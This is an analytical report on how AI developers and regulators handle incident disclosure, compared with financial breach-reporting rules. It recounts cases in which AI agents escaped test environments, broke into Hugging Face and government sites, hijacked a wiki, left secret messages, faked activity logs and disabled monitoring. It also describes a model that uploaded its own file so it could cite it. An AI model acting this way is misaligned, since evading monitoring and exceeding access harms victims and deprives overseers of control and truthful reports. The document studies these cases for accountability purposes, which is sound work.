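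The second disclosure was far more serious. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported the eleven-month lapse in its biological filters for contractors, about 15 months after the lapse began and about four months after it ended.

Anthropic probably spent part of the delay checking whether anyone had misused the models. According to The Next Web, it had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent in those eleven months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found at most a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

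Anthropic needed that search to judge the harm, but not to report that the filters had been off. It presumably knew this by April, when the lapse ended. A short notice then, followed by the search results, would have told outsiders about the problem months earlier. It could also have prompted other developers to check their own contractor platforms, one of the reasons Anthropic gave for disclosing the lapse.

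Anthropic disclosed the stolen API key in the same August report, again about four months after the outside tip, although the company had contained the problem within 90 minutes.

thezvi, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, came round to them because the August edition contained so much alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. His praise assumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst. There is some evidence on this point, from an unusual source. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check part of the draft for omissions. The model's review called that part largely faithful. But it also criticised Anthropic for redacting one incident entirely, which it rated among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned, and suggested an abstract version. Anthropic published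 the criticism and called it fair, but it kept the incident redacted.

### OpenAI's deadlines for misbehaving models

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* instead sets deadlines in days for individual cases. The company published it on 16 September 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had previously disclosed such behaviour ad hoc, often waiting until it could combine several cases in one report or in the documentation for a new model.

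Any employee may flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside and whether to publish, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. They put each case on one of three tracks:

- If a case needs little further work, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
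- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI aims to publish within 12 business days.
- If it is complex, and especially if it involves third parties, there is no fixed date.

These periods are short, with the longer one lasting about two and a half weeks. OpenAI also says it will favour transparency when it isn't sure how significant a case is, and that it may publish before fixing the behaviour. Both policies make it harder to postpone a report by calling for more study.

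The exception covers the cases that matter most. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The company would therefore have had no deadline for reporting the most severe model-driven incident it has disclosed, even though it would have had one for a model that uploaded a spreadsheet without permission. Going slowly in such a case is sensible because publishing details of an unrepaired weakness could help other attackers, but a dated first notice with few details would deal with that problem. OpenAI says only that it may issue an early notice, and that security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the details, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

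Fried and Sabin report the six- and 12-day deadlines but do not specify when the count begins. If it begins when an employee flags a case, the deadline also limits how long OpenAI's teams can spend sorting it. If it begins when the teams assign the case to a track, the sorting could take any length of time.

OpenAI's own staff make every decision in this process. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether a case needs further investigation, and ITPro adds that technical staff decide whether to publish. If they decide against it, an employee who wants the case disclosed can escalate it to senior leadership. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria could be more objective and wants to develop better ones with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

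The six cases that OpenAI published with the framework show how much faster its reporting would have to become. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI found the most recent case on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and another on 9 July, 69 days before. It had known of at least three others since 25 May, 114 days before.

In one of those three, a model had found the right answer to a question about large lakes but had no web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. This seems to have happened in October 2025. OpenAI took about seven months to discover it and almost four more to publish it. The new deadlines could shorten only the second period, because nobody can flag a case before noticing it.

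OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This definition doesn't naturally cover failures by OpenAI's staff, such as skipping a test promised in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. An incident can involve both misalignment and a broken promise, for instance if a model escapes from an environment that the company had promised to isolate. But if OpenAI released a model without the promised evaluation and the model then behaved as intended, there would be no misalignment to report.

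OpenAI voluntarily publishes its reports under the framework. According to The Indian Express, the company is also working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

### What the other developers have promised

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for a published framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found none. It did find that Google DeepMind had made a conditional promise to governments. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company aims to share relevant information with appropriate authorities where doing so will make frontier AI safer. This applies if the company assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level (a threshold of dangerous ability) and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

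Google DeepMind has kept wide discretion over reporting. It makes the assessment itself, promises only to "aim" to share information, and names no deadline or particular authority. The commitment concerns dangerous capabilities, so it would cover a breach only if the breach left such a capability without adequate safeguards.

The institute found no promise by Meta or xAI to notify a government. Meta publishes quarterly reports on matters such as influence campaigns on its social platforms, but had published nothing comparable on its frontier models. xAI said it aimed to be publicly transparent about its risk management policies, but did not mention reports on misuse or misalignment.

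Four of the five companies, all but xAI, also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their agreement covers weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to models, and worrying capabilities. A developer whose model weights were stolen might warn its competitors under the agreement even if no law required it to tell a government. The institute could not establish how the agreement works in practice.

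The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at government agencies for particular areas of risk, such as biology and cybersecurity. That is faster and more specific than anything the institute recorded for the five American companies, but the source is the company's own survey answer.

### Who would hear of a breach?

| Promise | Recipient | What sets it off | Timing |
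|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: staff reports | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if the report concerns the officer | Suspected breach | When staff choose |
| Anthropic: board updates | Board | Any staff report, substantiated or not | Quarterly |
| Anthropic: urgent notice | Board; the public only if Anthropic chooses | Substantiated breach with a material safety risk | "Promptly" |
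| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Public, with redactions | Noteworthy deviation from the safeguards last described; missed Roadmap goal | Every three to six months |
| OpenAI: misalignment reports | Public | Model behaviour that OpenAI decides to disclose | Six or 12 business days; no fixed date for complex cases |
| Google DeepMind: notice of dangerous capability (as of November 2025) | Government | Critical capability level with an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | No deadline |
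| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Other member companies | Vulnerabilities, unauthorised access, worrying capabilities | Unclear |

These promises would have different results for the three invented breaches. At a company with Anthropic's policy, the employee who found no results for the missed evaluation could report it on day 1, and the board would hear of it by the next quarterly update. By day 40 the company has confirmed the breach, but the late tests have shown little risk, so it would not have to notify anyone urgently. The public might never hear of the breach.

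In the crossed-threshold case, the developer concludes on day 40 that its model had already crossed the threshold at release. Anthropic's policy would then call for a discussion of the threshold in the next Risk Report. Google DeepMind's promise might have applied earlier, while customers were using the model without the safeguards, but only if the developer had judged the danger material to public safety before it finished testing. After adding the safeguards, the developer could say the risk was no longer unmitigated.

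If the company in the invented case had OpenAI's framework, the framework wouldn't apply to the lapsed control, because a routine software update switched off the approval step and no model misbehaved. If one of the company's own AI agents had switched off the step without permission, the case would qualify as misalignment. The company might then disclose it publicly within 12 business days, or at some unspecified later date if the missing logs made the investigation complex.

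## How did reporting work in the incidents of 2026?

Several AI developers' models broke into outside systems during 2026, and the public usually learned of it weeks or months later. Anthropic took about three months to notice its models' April intrusion, then disclosed it within a week. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a German website but did not disclose this until journalists found out. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report of even the best-known case, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In November, the state sued OpenAI over that attack under consumer protection and public nuisance law.

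### Who knew what, and when

In July, hundreds of agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to have no internet access. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents were its own, according to the timeline in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days after the event.

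OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity well before then, in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But outsiders can't tell how much the company understood at the time. OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate the attack, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore can't show whether OpenAI had grounds for suspicion in May, or whether it broke a promise in its own safety framework.

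In the German case, also from the spring, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant wiki, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Reuters journalists revealed the episode on 4 September. OpenAI then said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

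In June, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that one of the sites was a health statistics portal. Neither article gives the date OpenAI discovered the access or told the Australian government about it.

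The table sets these cases beside Anthropic's intrusions.

| Event | Developer's awareness | Notice to those affected or to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Irregular activity seen in May; attack known days after it happened, when Hugging Face told OpenAI | Hugging Face already knew | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German wiki, May | OpenAI officials knew; date not given | Not given | Reuters journalists on 4 September |
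| OpenAI's models take data from Australian government sites, June | Not given | Not given | In California's complaint of 16 November, if not before |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's models carry out a fourth intrusion, January | August | Not given | 9 September |

Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state alleges that in some of those cases the agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The people in those records had reason to want prompt notice, regardless of what the incident showed about the models.

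After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised to give government authorities a technical report once it had finished its review, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. By then, 15 state attorneys general had written to the company about the attack in a letter dated 3 August. OpenAI could have sent a short notice first and the technical report later, but no American law required either unless the attack qualified as a critical safety incident.

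### Late detection and late reporting

A long gap between an incident and its publication can mean that the developer took a long time to notice the incident, stayed silent after noticing it, or both. The next table separates the time before the developer noticed from the time between noticing and publication. Where a source gives only the month, the figures cover the whole range of possible dates. The last row is the case from the previous section in which a model uploaded a file in order to cite it.

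| Incident | From event to awareness | From awareness to publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Days | Days |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Unknown | Up to 126 days |
| Anthropic: earliest of the three intrusions | 85 to 114 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic: January intrusion | 182 to 242 days | 9 to 39 days |
| OpenAI: uploaded file, October 2025 | About 7 months | At least 114 days |

Anthropic's main problem was detection. A law giving it 15 days from discovery to report the first three intrusions would not have made it report sooner, because it published within six days of identifying them. To report sooner, it would have needed to monitor its tests better or search its old transcripts earlier. It began the search that found the intrusions only after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted it to look. If OpenAI had published the German case in May or June, Anthropic might have started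 looking earlier, though the two cases were different enough that this is only a guess.

OpenAI decided that the German wiki incident didn't need to be reported. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped, because a deadline matters only once the developer accepts that an event is reportable. One of OpenAI's reasons was that the activity fell short of a security incident. Whether that is a good reason depends on how serious an event must be before a rule requires a report, and a reasonable rule might well exclude some unauthorised activity on a disused site. OpenAI's other reason, that it had already reported similar behaviour, is weaker. If a model keeps misbehaving after its developer has described the problem, outsiders learn from a further report that the fix hasn't worked or that the behaviour is common.

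In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack soon after learning of it, but the victim had noticed it first. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs of its agents escaping the test environment. A duty to report suspicions could have produced an early notice if OpenAI ignored the signs, but no reporting deadline would have started if it missed them.

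The Business Times notes that OpenAI also acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them publicly. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The Indian Express found that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported similar incidents months after they happened.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

At a hearing of California's legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His interpretation matters because his office receives the reports, though no court has ruled on the question. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that nobody has attributed to this attack.

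The press accounts don't suggest that anyone took OpenAI's model weights. The agents broke into another company's systems to get the answers to their test. The state alleges that, in one incident, agents obtained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Even if that access had extended to the weights, SB 53 would require a report only if death or bodily injury had followed.

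**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The attack hurt nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm to Hugging Face as limited. It therefore fell far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The attack fits the ordinary meaning of **loss of control**, because OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet and hundreds of them attacked a company there. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

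Deception of the developer is the only kind of reportable incident that requires no harm, and it is much harder to rule out than the others. A developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and did so in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve their task. In late August, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. Snow had testified about two weeks earlier, so he couldn't have taken the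 published findings into account.

The attack probably met the condition about evaluations as well. SB 53's reporting duty excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question, though Mission Local describes it as excluding all evaluations. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, apparently not to see whether the agents would attack a real company.

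Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, since an attack that did limited harm is a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Someone arguing the opposite could cite OpenAI's own words. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. But SB 53 doesn't define how large an increase in risk is "material". With the evidence of faked logs, the attack looks closer to qualifying than it did in July, but a developer could still defend a decision not to report.

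Arnold and Llerena also object that a report is meant to produce information about deception and risk, so a law shouldn't require the developer to have that information first. The problem is worse when a company would rather not report, because it can avoid finding out by investigating less.

Lawmakers added the harm requirements by amendment while considering the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, they narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had described the bill on the California State Senate website as requiring reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". The Hugging Face attack would clearly have been reportable under that description.

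Wiener believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would also have covered the attack. The bill would have required yearly outside audits, which could have included the safeguards that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, and his claim is hard to test because the audits never began.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is fair, because an office that received a report of every stolen password would struggle to find the serious cases. But a rule could exclude stolen passwords and still cover an attack on another company by hundreds of a developer's own agents. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for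 California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the German incident or the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. A later discovery may fit the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply, but OpenAI would still have to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

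At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report breaches of their own frameworks, so the state had no list of breaches she could check.

### When a report would have been due

If the attack had qualified as a critical safety incident, California would have allowed 15 days from discovery to report it. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, and the table applies their deadline to the same events. Stanciuc doesn't date Hugging Face's warning to OpenAI, so the first row uses the day Hugging Face went public as an assumed date.

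| Date from which the deadline runs | Due under a 15-day rule | Due under a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July: Hugging Face announces the breach | 31 July | 19 July |
| 21 July: OpenAI announces that the agents were its own | 5 August | 24 July |
| Late August: METR and Redwood Research publish evidence of faked logs | 15 September at the latest | 3 September at the latest |

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would have come well within California's 15-day deadline. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have been two days late if OpenAI had learned enough on 16 July, and on time if OpenAI had first linked its agents to the attack on 19 July or later.

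The table includes the last row because the attack could qualify only as deception, and the public evidence of deception came in late August. OpenAI had the logs and presumably knew sooner, so its deadline would have been earlier. A company acting in good faith could still have concluded in July that it had no deceptive model to report, then found in August that it had one. Under New York's reasonable-belief test, the 72 hours could have started before the company formally reached that finding.

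A duty to report suspected containment failures might have applied much earlier. If the irregular activity in May had been enough to trigger it, a 15-day deadline would have expired by 15 June, weeks before the attack. The outside investigators could not examine whether the activity was enough.

Even an on-time report might have given California little new information, because OpenAI's announcement of 21 July already contained much of what SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena note that the announcement left open how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack, how quickly it alerted those affected, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how well it had secured the test environment. A developer could answer none of these questions and still comply with SB 53. California probably lost more from the law's narrow definition in the German case, where OpenAI had published nothing and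 a required report would have given officials months of notice.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

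Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and that it let agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK, he argues that the benefits of such testing to society don't justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online.

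He wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements or affected users instead. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order to change its testing and the loss of profits would probably matter more than the penalties.

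As International Business Times UK describes them, neither claim is that OpenAI failed to report an incident. This is consistent with the Office of Emergency Services' earlier testimony that the Hugging Face attack required no report. An Unfair Competition Law claim can rest on an unlawful practice, so Bonta could in principle have argued that OpenAI broke SB 53, but he would have had to contradict the state office that receives the reports.

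He does criticise OpenAI for secrecy, arguing that nobody knows the full extent of its violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press. His office subpoenaed the company in September and, Stanciuc reports, complains that it sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. These complaints concern what OpenAI told the public and how it answered investigators, whereas a reporting duty would have required it to report any breaches before anyone asked.

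According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK cautions that these are cases reported by the company, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state says it can't tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

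The figure does show how few of its cases OpenAI had published. In September it released six case reports and, according to The Business Times, described them as an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents. A careful reader would have known that there were more cases, but not that there were dozens. A periodic report with just a count of incidents by severity would have provided that information without a subpoena.

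OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models support his point that the problem is widespread, but they don't show whether OpenAI misled people about its own testing. He also denied stonewalling. He said OpenAI had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The state disputes this and points to the Australian health portal.

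Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit could lead a judge to order better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. The lawsuit may therefore give California some of the information that its reporting law didn't require. But Bonta filed the case four months after the attack, and the public may never see the evidence if the two sides settle.

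## How do financial regulators set thresholds and deadlines?

Financial firms in the UK, Australia and the United States must tell a regulator when they commit serious breaches of its rules, even if nobody has lost money. The countries differ in how certain a firm must be before it has to report. A British firm must report a significant breach that may have happened. An Australian firm has 30 days to report from when it knows of reasonable grounds to believe that one has happened. An American broker has 30 days from when it concluded, or should have concluded, that it broke the rules.

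Financial firms' duties to report their own breaches are the closest existing models for requiring AI developers to do the same. Financial firms mostly report breaches of rules that someone else wrote, whereas AI developers write their own safety frameworks. The difference is smaller in California, where a large developer that breaks its published framework also breaks the law.

### The UK: a breach that may have happened

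The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, insurers, brokers and other financial firms. Its Principle 11 requires a firm to be open with its regulators and to disclose anything about itself of which the FCA "would reasonably expect notice". The FCA's rulebook sets out more specific duties in *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*, last updated on 1 June 2026.

A firm must notify the FCA immediately once it becomes aware, or has information which reasonably suggests, that a significant breach of the FCA's rules has occurred, may have occurred or may occur in the foreseeable future. The threshold is low because the information need only reasonably suggest that a breach is possible. It is also objective, so a firm that holds such information must report even if its managers haven't drawn that inference.

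An archived version in the PRA Rulebook shows that the FCA's predecessor was already using the same words in July 2006 for matters with a serious regulatory impact, such as a firm no longer meeting the conditions of its licence.

The word "significant" excludes minor breaches from the reporting requirement. Firms have to consider the potential losses to customers or themselves, how often the breach happened, what it implies about their systems and controls, and whether they were slow to find or fix it. A small breach can therefore become reportable if the firm neglects it. A firm must also report any breach of a requirement in the Financial Services and Markets Act, the main statute for the sector, even if the breach isn't significant.

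For events that haven't happened yet, the FCA expects firms to consider both how likely they are and how serious they would be. A firm may therefore have to report a small chance of a disaster but not a small chance of a minor loss. This approach would suit the possible theft of model weights, which may seem unlikely on the evidence but would be very serious if it happened.

Principle 11 also covers significant failures in a firm's systems or controls, whether or not they broke a specific rule. Under an equivalent duty, the developer in the invented case of the lapsed control would probably have to report on day 1, even if it didn't yet know whether anyone had copied the weights.

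The FCA explains in its guidance on fraud that it wants to hear about suspicions early so that it can learn what kinds of fraud people are attempting and, if necessary, act before other firms or consumers suffer. It also makes early notice easy to give. A firm can give notice under Principle 11 orally, and the FCA suggests a telephone call for some urgent matters. A written notice of a breach should give the circumstances, identify the rule and describe any steps the firm has taken or plans to take. A firm can provide most of this information before it knows the cause of the breach.

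### How a British firm can still be late

Firms have to decide whether a breach is significant, and the law firm Mills & Reeve observes that even the detailed guidance leaves much to their subjective judgement. A firm that doesn't want to report can therefore decide that the breach is minor. A requirement to report immediately also doesn't help the regulator if nobody in the firm recognises that there is something to report.

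The FCA's case against Bank of Scotland shows how long a firm can delay full disclosure. In early 2007 the bank identified suspicious conduct in its Reading team for struggling business customers. By May it knew that a director there had approved lending beyond his authority, and that it would lose a substantial amount. It did not fully disclose its suspicions to the regulator until July 2009, about 26 months later. The FCA fined the bank £45.5 million in 2019 for breaching Principle 11. By then, a court had jailed the director and five other people for their parts in a fraud.

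The FCA found no evidence that anyone at the bank had realised, or even thought about, the consequences of not informing the authorities. The bank had far more than the minimum evidence that SUP 15.3 requires, so an even lower threshold wouldn't have produced an earlier report. The bank needed someone responsible for checking whether the investigation had uncovered anything it should report to the regulator.

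The FCA has since set numerical thresholds for some of the matters it expects firms to report. Under guidance that took effect on 1 June 2026, firms should notify it of circumstances they consider may lead to significant total compensation, defined as at least £10 million or half of the firm's annual revenue from the product. They should also notify it if two or more consumers may each lose more than £10,000. GRIP's *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification*, a compliance news article, describes the changes as widening the circumstances in which firms must consider notifying. The thresholds leave less room for argument about how serious the losses must be, but firms are still expected to notify the FCA even if they only think the losses may happen. A further version of SUP 15.3 takes effect on 18 March 2027.

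In 2016 the UK removed a duty on firms to report known or suspected breaches of the conduct rules for individual staff, according to RegAlert's *PS16/6*, a summary of the FCA's policy statement. Firms still had to report disciplinary action, so they report some individual misconduct only after they have dealt with it. They must still report a significant breach by the firm itself as soon as they reasonably suspect one.

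The FCA also keeps its routine and urgent reports separate. Firms notify it annually about certain breaches of the individual conduct rules. If the same facts also amount to a significant breach by the firm, the firm must report that immediately without waiting for the annual return, because the two notices have different deadlines and contents.

### Australia: a limit on investigations

Australia rewrote its reporting duty because firms were taking years to report. Under the old law, a financial firm had to report a significant breach within ten business days of becoming aware of it. In 2018 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises these firms, reviewed how twelve financial groups had complied and found that the major banks took an average of 1,726 days, more than four and a half years, to identify a significant breach. They then took an average of 150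 days from starting an investigation to reporting the breach.

Only about one in seven of the breaches that ASIC reviewed across the twelve groups missed the ten-day deadline. Firms could investigate for months and still report on time, because they started counting the ten days only after deciding that a breach had happened and was significant. Shortening the deadline to five days would have cut the total of about 150 days by only five.

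After a royal commission into misconduct in the financial industry, the Australian parliament changed when the reporting period starts, with effect from October 2021. According to ASIC's *Reportable situations for AFS and credit licensees*, a firm generally has 30 calendar days to report after it first knows that there are reasonable grounds to believe a reportable situation has arisen, or is reckless about whether there are. A firm is reckless if it knows there is a substantial risk that such grounds exist and unjustifiably ignores it. The 30-day period is longer than the previous one but starts much earlier. The law firm TurksLegal emphasises in *New breach reporting obligations* that reasonable grounds are an objective standard, so a firm's sincere doubts don't necessarily postpone its deadline.

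The most distinctive change is that an investigation into a possible significant breach itself becomes reportable if it continues for more than 30 days, according to ASIC's *Reportable situations*. The firm then has 30 days to send the report. An investigation started on 1 March would become reportable on 31 March, and the report would be due by 30 April. If the firm later concludes that no significant breach occurred, it must report that too.

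This removes most of the benefit of prolonging an investigation. ASIC only needs to know when the investigation began, so it doesn't have to prove that the firm was stalling. The drawback is that ASIC will also receive reports about investigations that find nothing.

The reform also limited firms' discretion to decide how serious a breach is. The law automatically treats certain breaches as significant, including breaches of many provisions that carry civil penalties and breaches that cause customers material loss. Firms still judge whether other breaches are significant. *Are you ready for the new breach reporting regime* (2021), an article in the trade journal FS Advice, predicted that automatic reporting would substantially increase the number of reports.

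ASIC lets firms report several breaches together if all have a single, specific root cause, and add later instances by updating the report, according to Ashurst's *How to comply with the new breach reporting regime*. Mondaq's *Breach reporting* says firms have 90 days rather than 30 to report a breach if its underlying circumstances are the same as, or substantially similar to, those of an earlier one.

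A firm can still gain time before it accepts that it is investigating, for example by calling the first few weeks a preliminary inquiry. Before the rules began, the FSC, which represents Australian investment and superannuation firms, asked ASIC for more guidance on the meaning of "investigation" and "reasonable grounds to believe". The penalties discourage firms from stretching these terms. Hall & Wilcox's *Once more unto the breach* notes that failing to report on time can bring a civil penalty and is also a strict liability offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the firm intended to be late.

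None of this directly shortens the 1,726 days that the major banks took to notice their breaches. A firm can't know of reasonable grounds, or ignore a known risk, if nobody has looked for problems. Australia partly addresses this by requiring firms to report certain conduct by financial advisers and mortgage brokers who represent other firms. The regulator can then learn of misconduct that the adviser's or broker's own firm has missed or ignored.

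### The United States: a breach the firm has concluded happened

American brokerage firms report to FINRA, a private regulator supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements* gives a firm 30 calendar days to report after it "has concluded or reasonably should have concluded" that the firm or someone associated with it violated a financial law or a regulator's rules. FINRA last amended the rule in October 2020, and the 30-day deadline still applies.

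Suspecting a violation doesn't by itself require a firm to report it to FINRA. FINRA's *Rule 4530 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a firm that has recently become aware of a potential violation and is still gathering facts. The firm doesn't have to report within 30 days of becoming aware. FINRA asks whether a reasonable person, considering the available facts, would have concluded that a reportable violation occurred. If that person couldn't tell either way, the firm doesn't have to report.

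In the case of the missed evaluation, the employee has information on day 1 suggesting that the company may have released a model without the tests it promised. A rule like the British FCA's would require immediate notice if the lapse was significant. Under a rule like FINRA's, the developer could still be waiting to report on day 10, because its lawyers disagreed about whether an exemption applied. If they settled the question on day 40, the report would be due on day 70.

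FINRA also sets a high threshold for seriousness when the firm itself is at fault. It expects a report only if the conduct has widespread or potentially widespread impact, or results from a material failure of the firm's systems, policies or practices that involves numerous customers, multiple errors or large sums. A single missed evaluation that proved harmless might never qualify. The lapsed control is more likely to qualify, since one failure left the company without its approval step for three weeks.

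FINRA sets a high threshold partly because it doesn't want to discourage firms from correcting problems. It accepts that a firm may take remedial steps over someone's conduct and still reasonably not conclude that a violation occurred. A manager can retrain a broker after a doubtful trade without creating a duty to report. If doubt alone were reportable, managers might be slower to intervene. FINRA also inspects firms itself and doesn't require them to report a violation that its examiners have already identified in substantially the same terms.

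The obvious way to delay a report is to keep gathering facts. FINRA forbids firms to delay an investigation intentionally or negligently, and the words "should have concluded" cover a firm that refuses to draw an obvious conclusion. But FINRA sets no maximum length for an investigation. To show that a firm was late, FINRA would have to reconstruct what the firm knew each week and decide when a reasonable person would have been sure. ASIC only has to count the days, because an investigation that lasts more than 30 days is itself reportable.

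Firms can also be late because the person who makes the decision never hears of the problem. FINRA tells them to name who decides whether a violation occurred and is reportable, and to set out how staff pass potential violations to that person. This step seems to have been missing at Bank of Scotland. It doesn't always work, though. FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting* lists, among other problems, staff not telling their compliance departments about written complaints and other events because they didn't know they had to. FINRA can at least see that a report is late once it arrives. According to FINRA's *How to Report Disclosure Events*, reports filed after 30 days appear as late on a firm's timeliness report card.

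### What FINRA collects every quarter

FINRA receives less certain information through other reporting requirements. A firm must report certain events, including a written complaint alleging theft or forgery, within 30 days of when it knew or should have known of them. It doesn't have to decide whether the complaint is true. FINRA moved the requirement to report a firm's own conclusions into a separate paragraph of the rule to clarify which standard applied to those conclusions (Federal Register, 2010). A firm can know at once that a customer has accused a broker of theft, but may need weeks to conclude that the broker is guilty.

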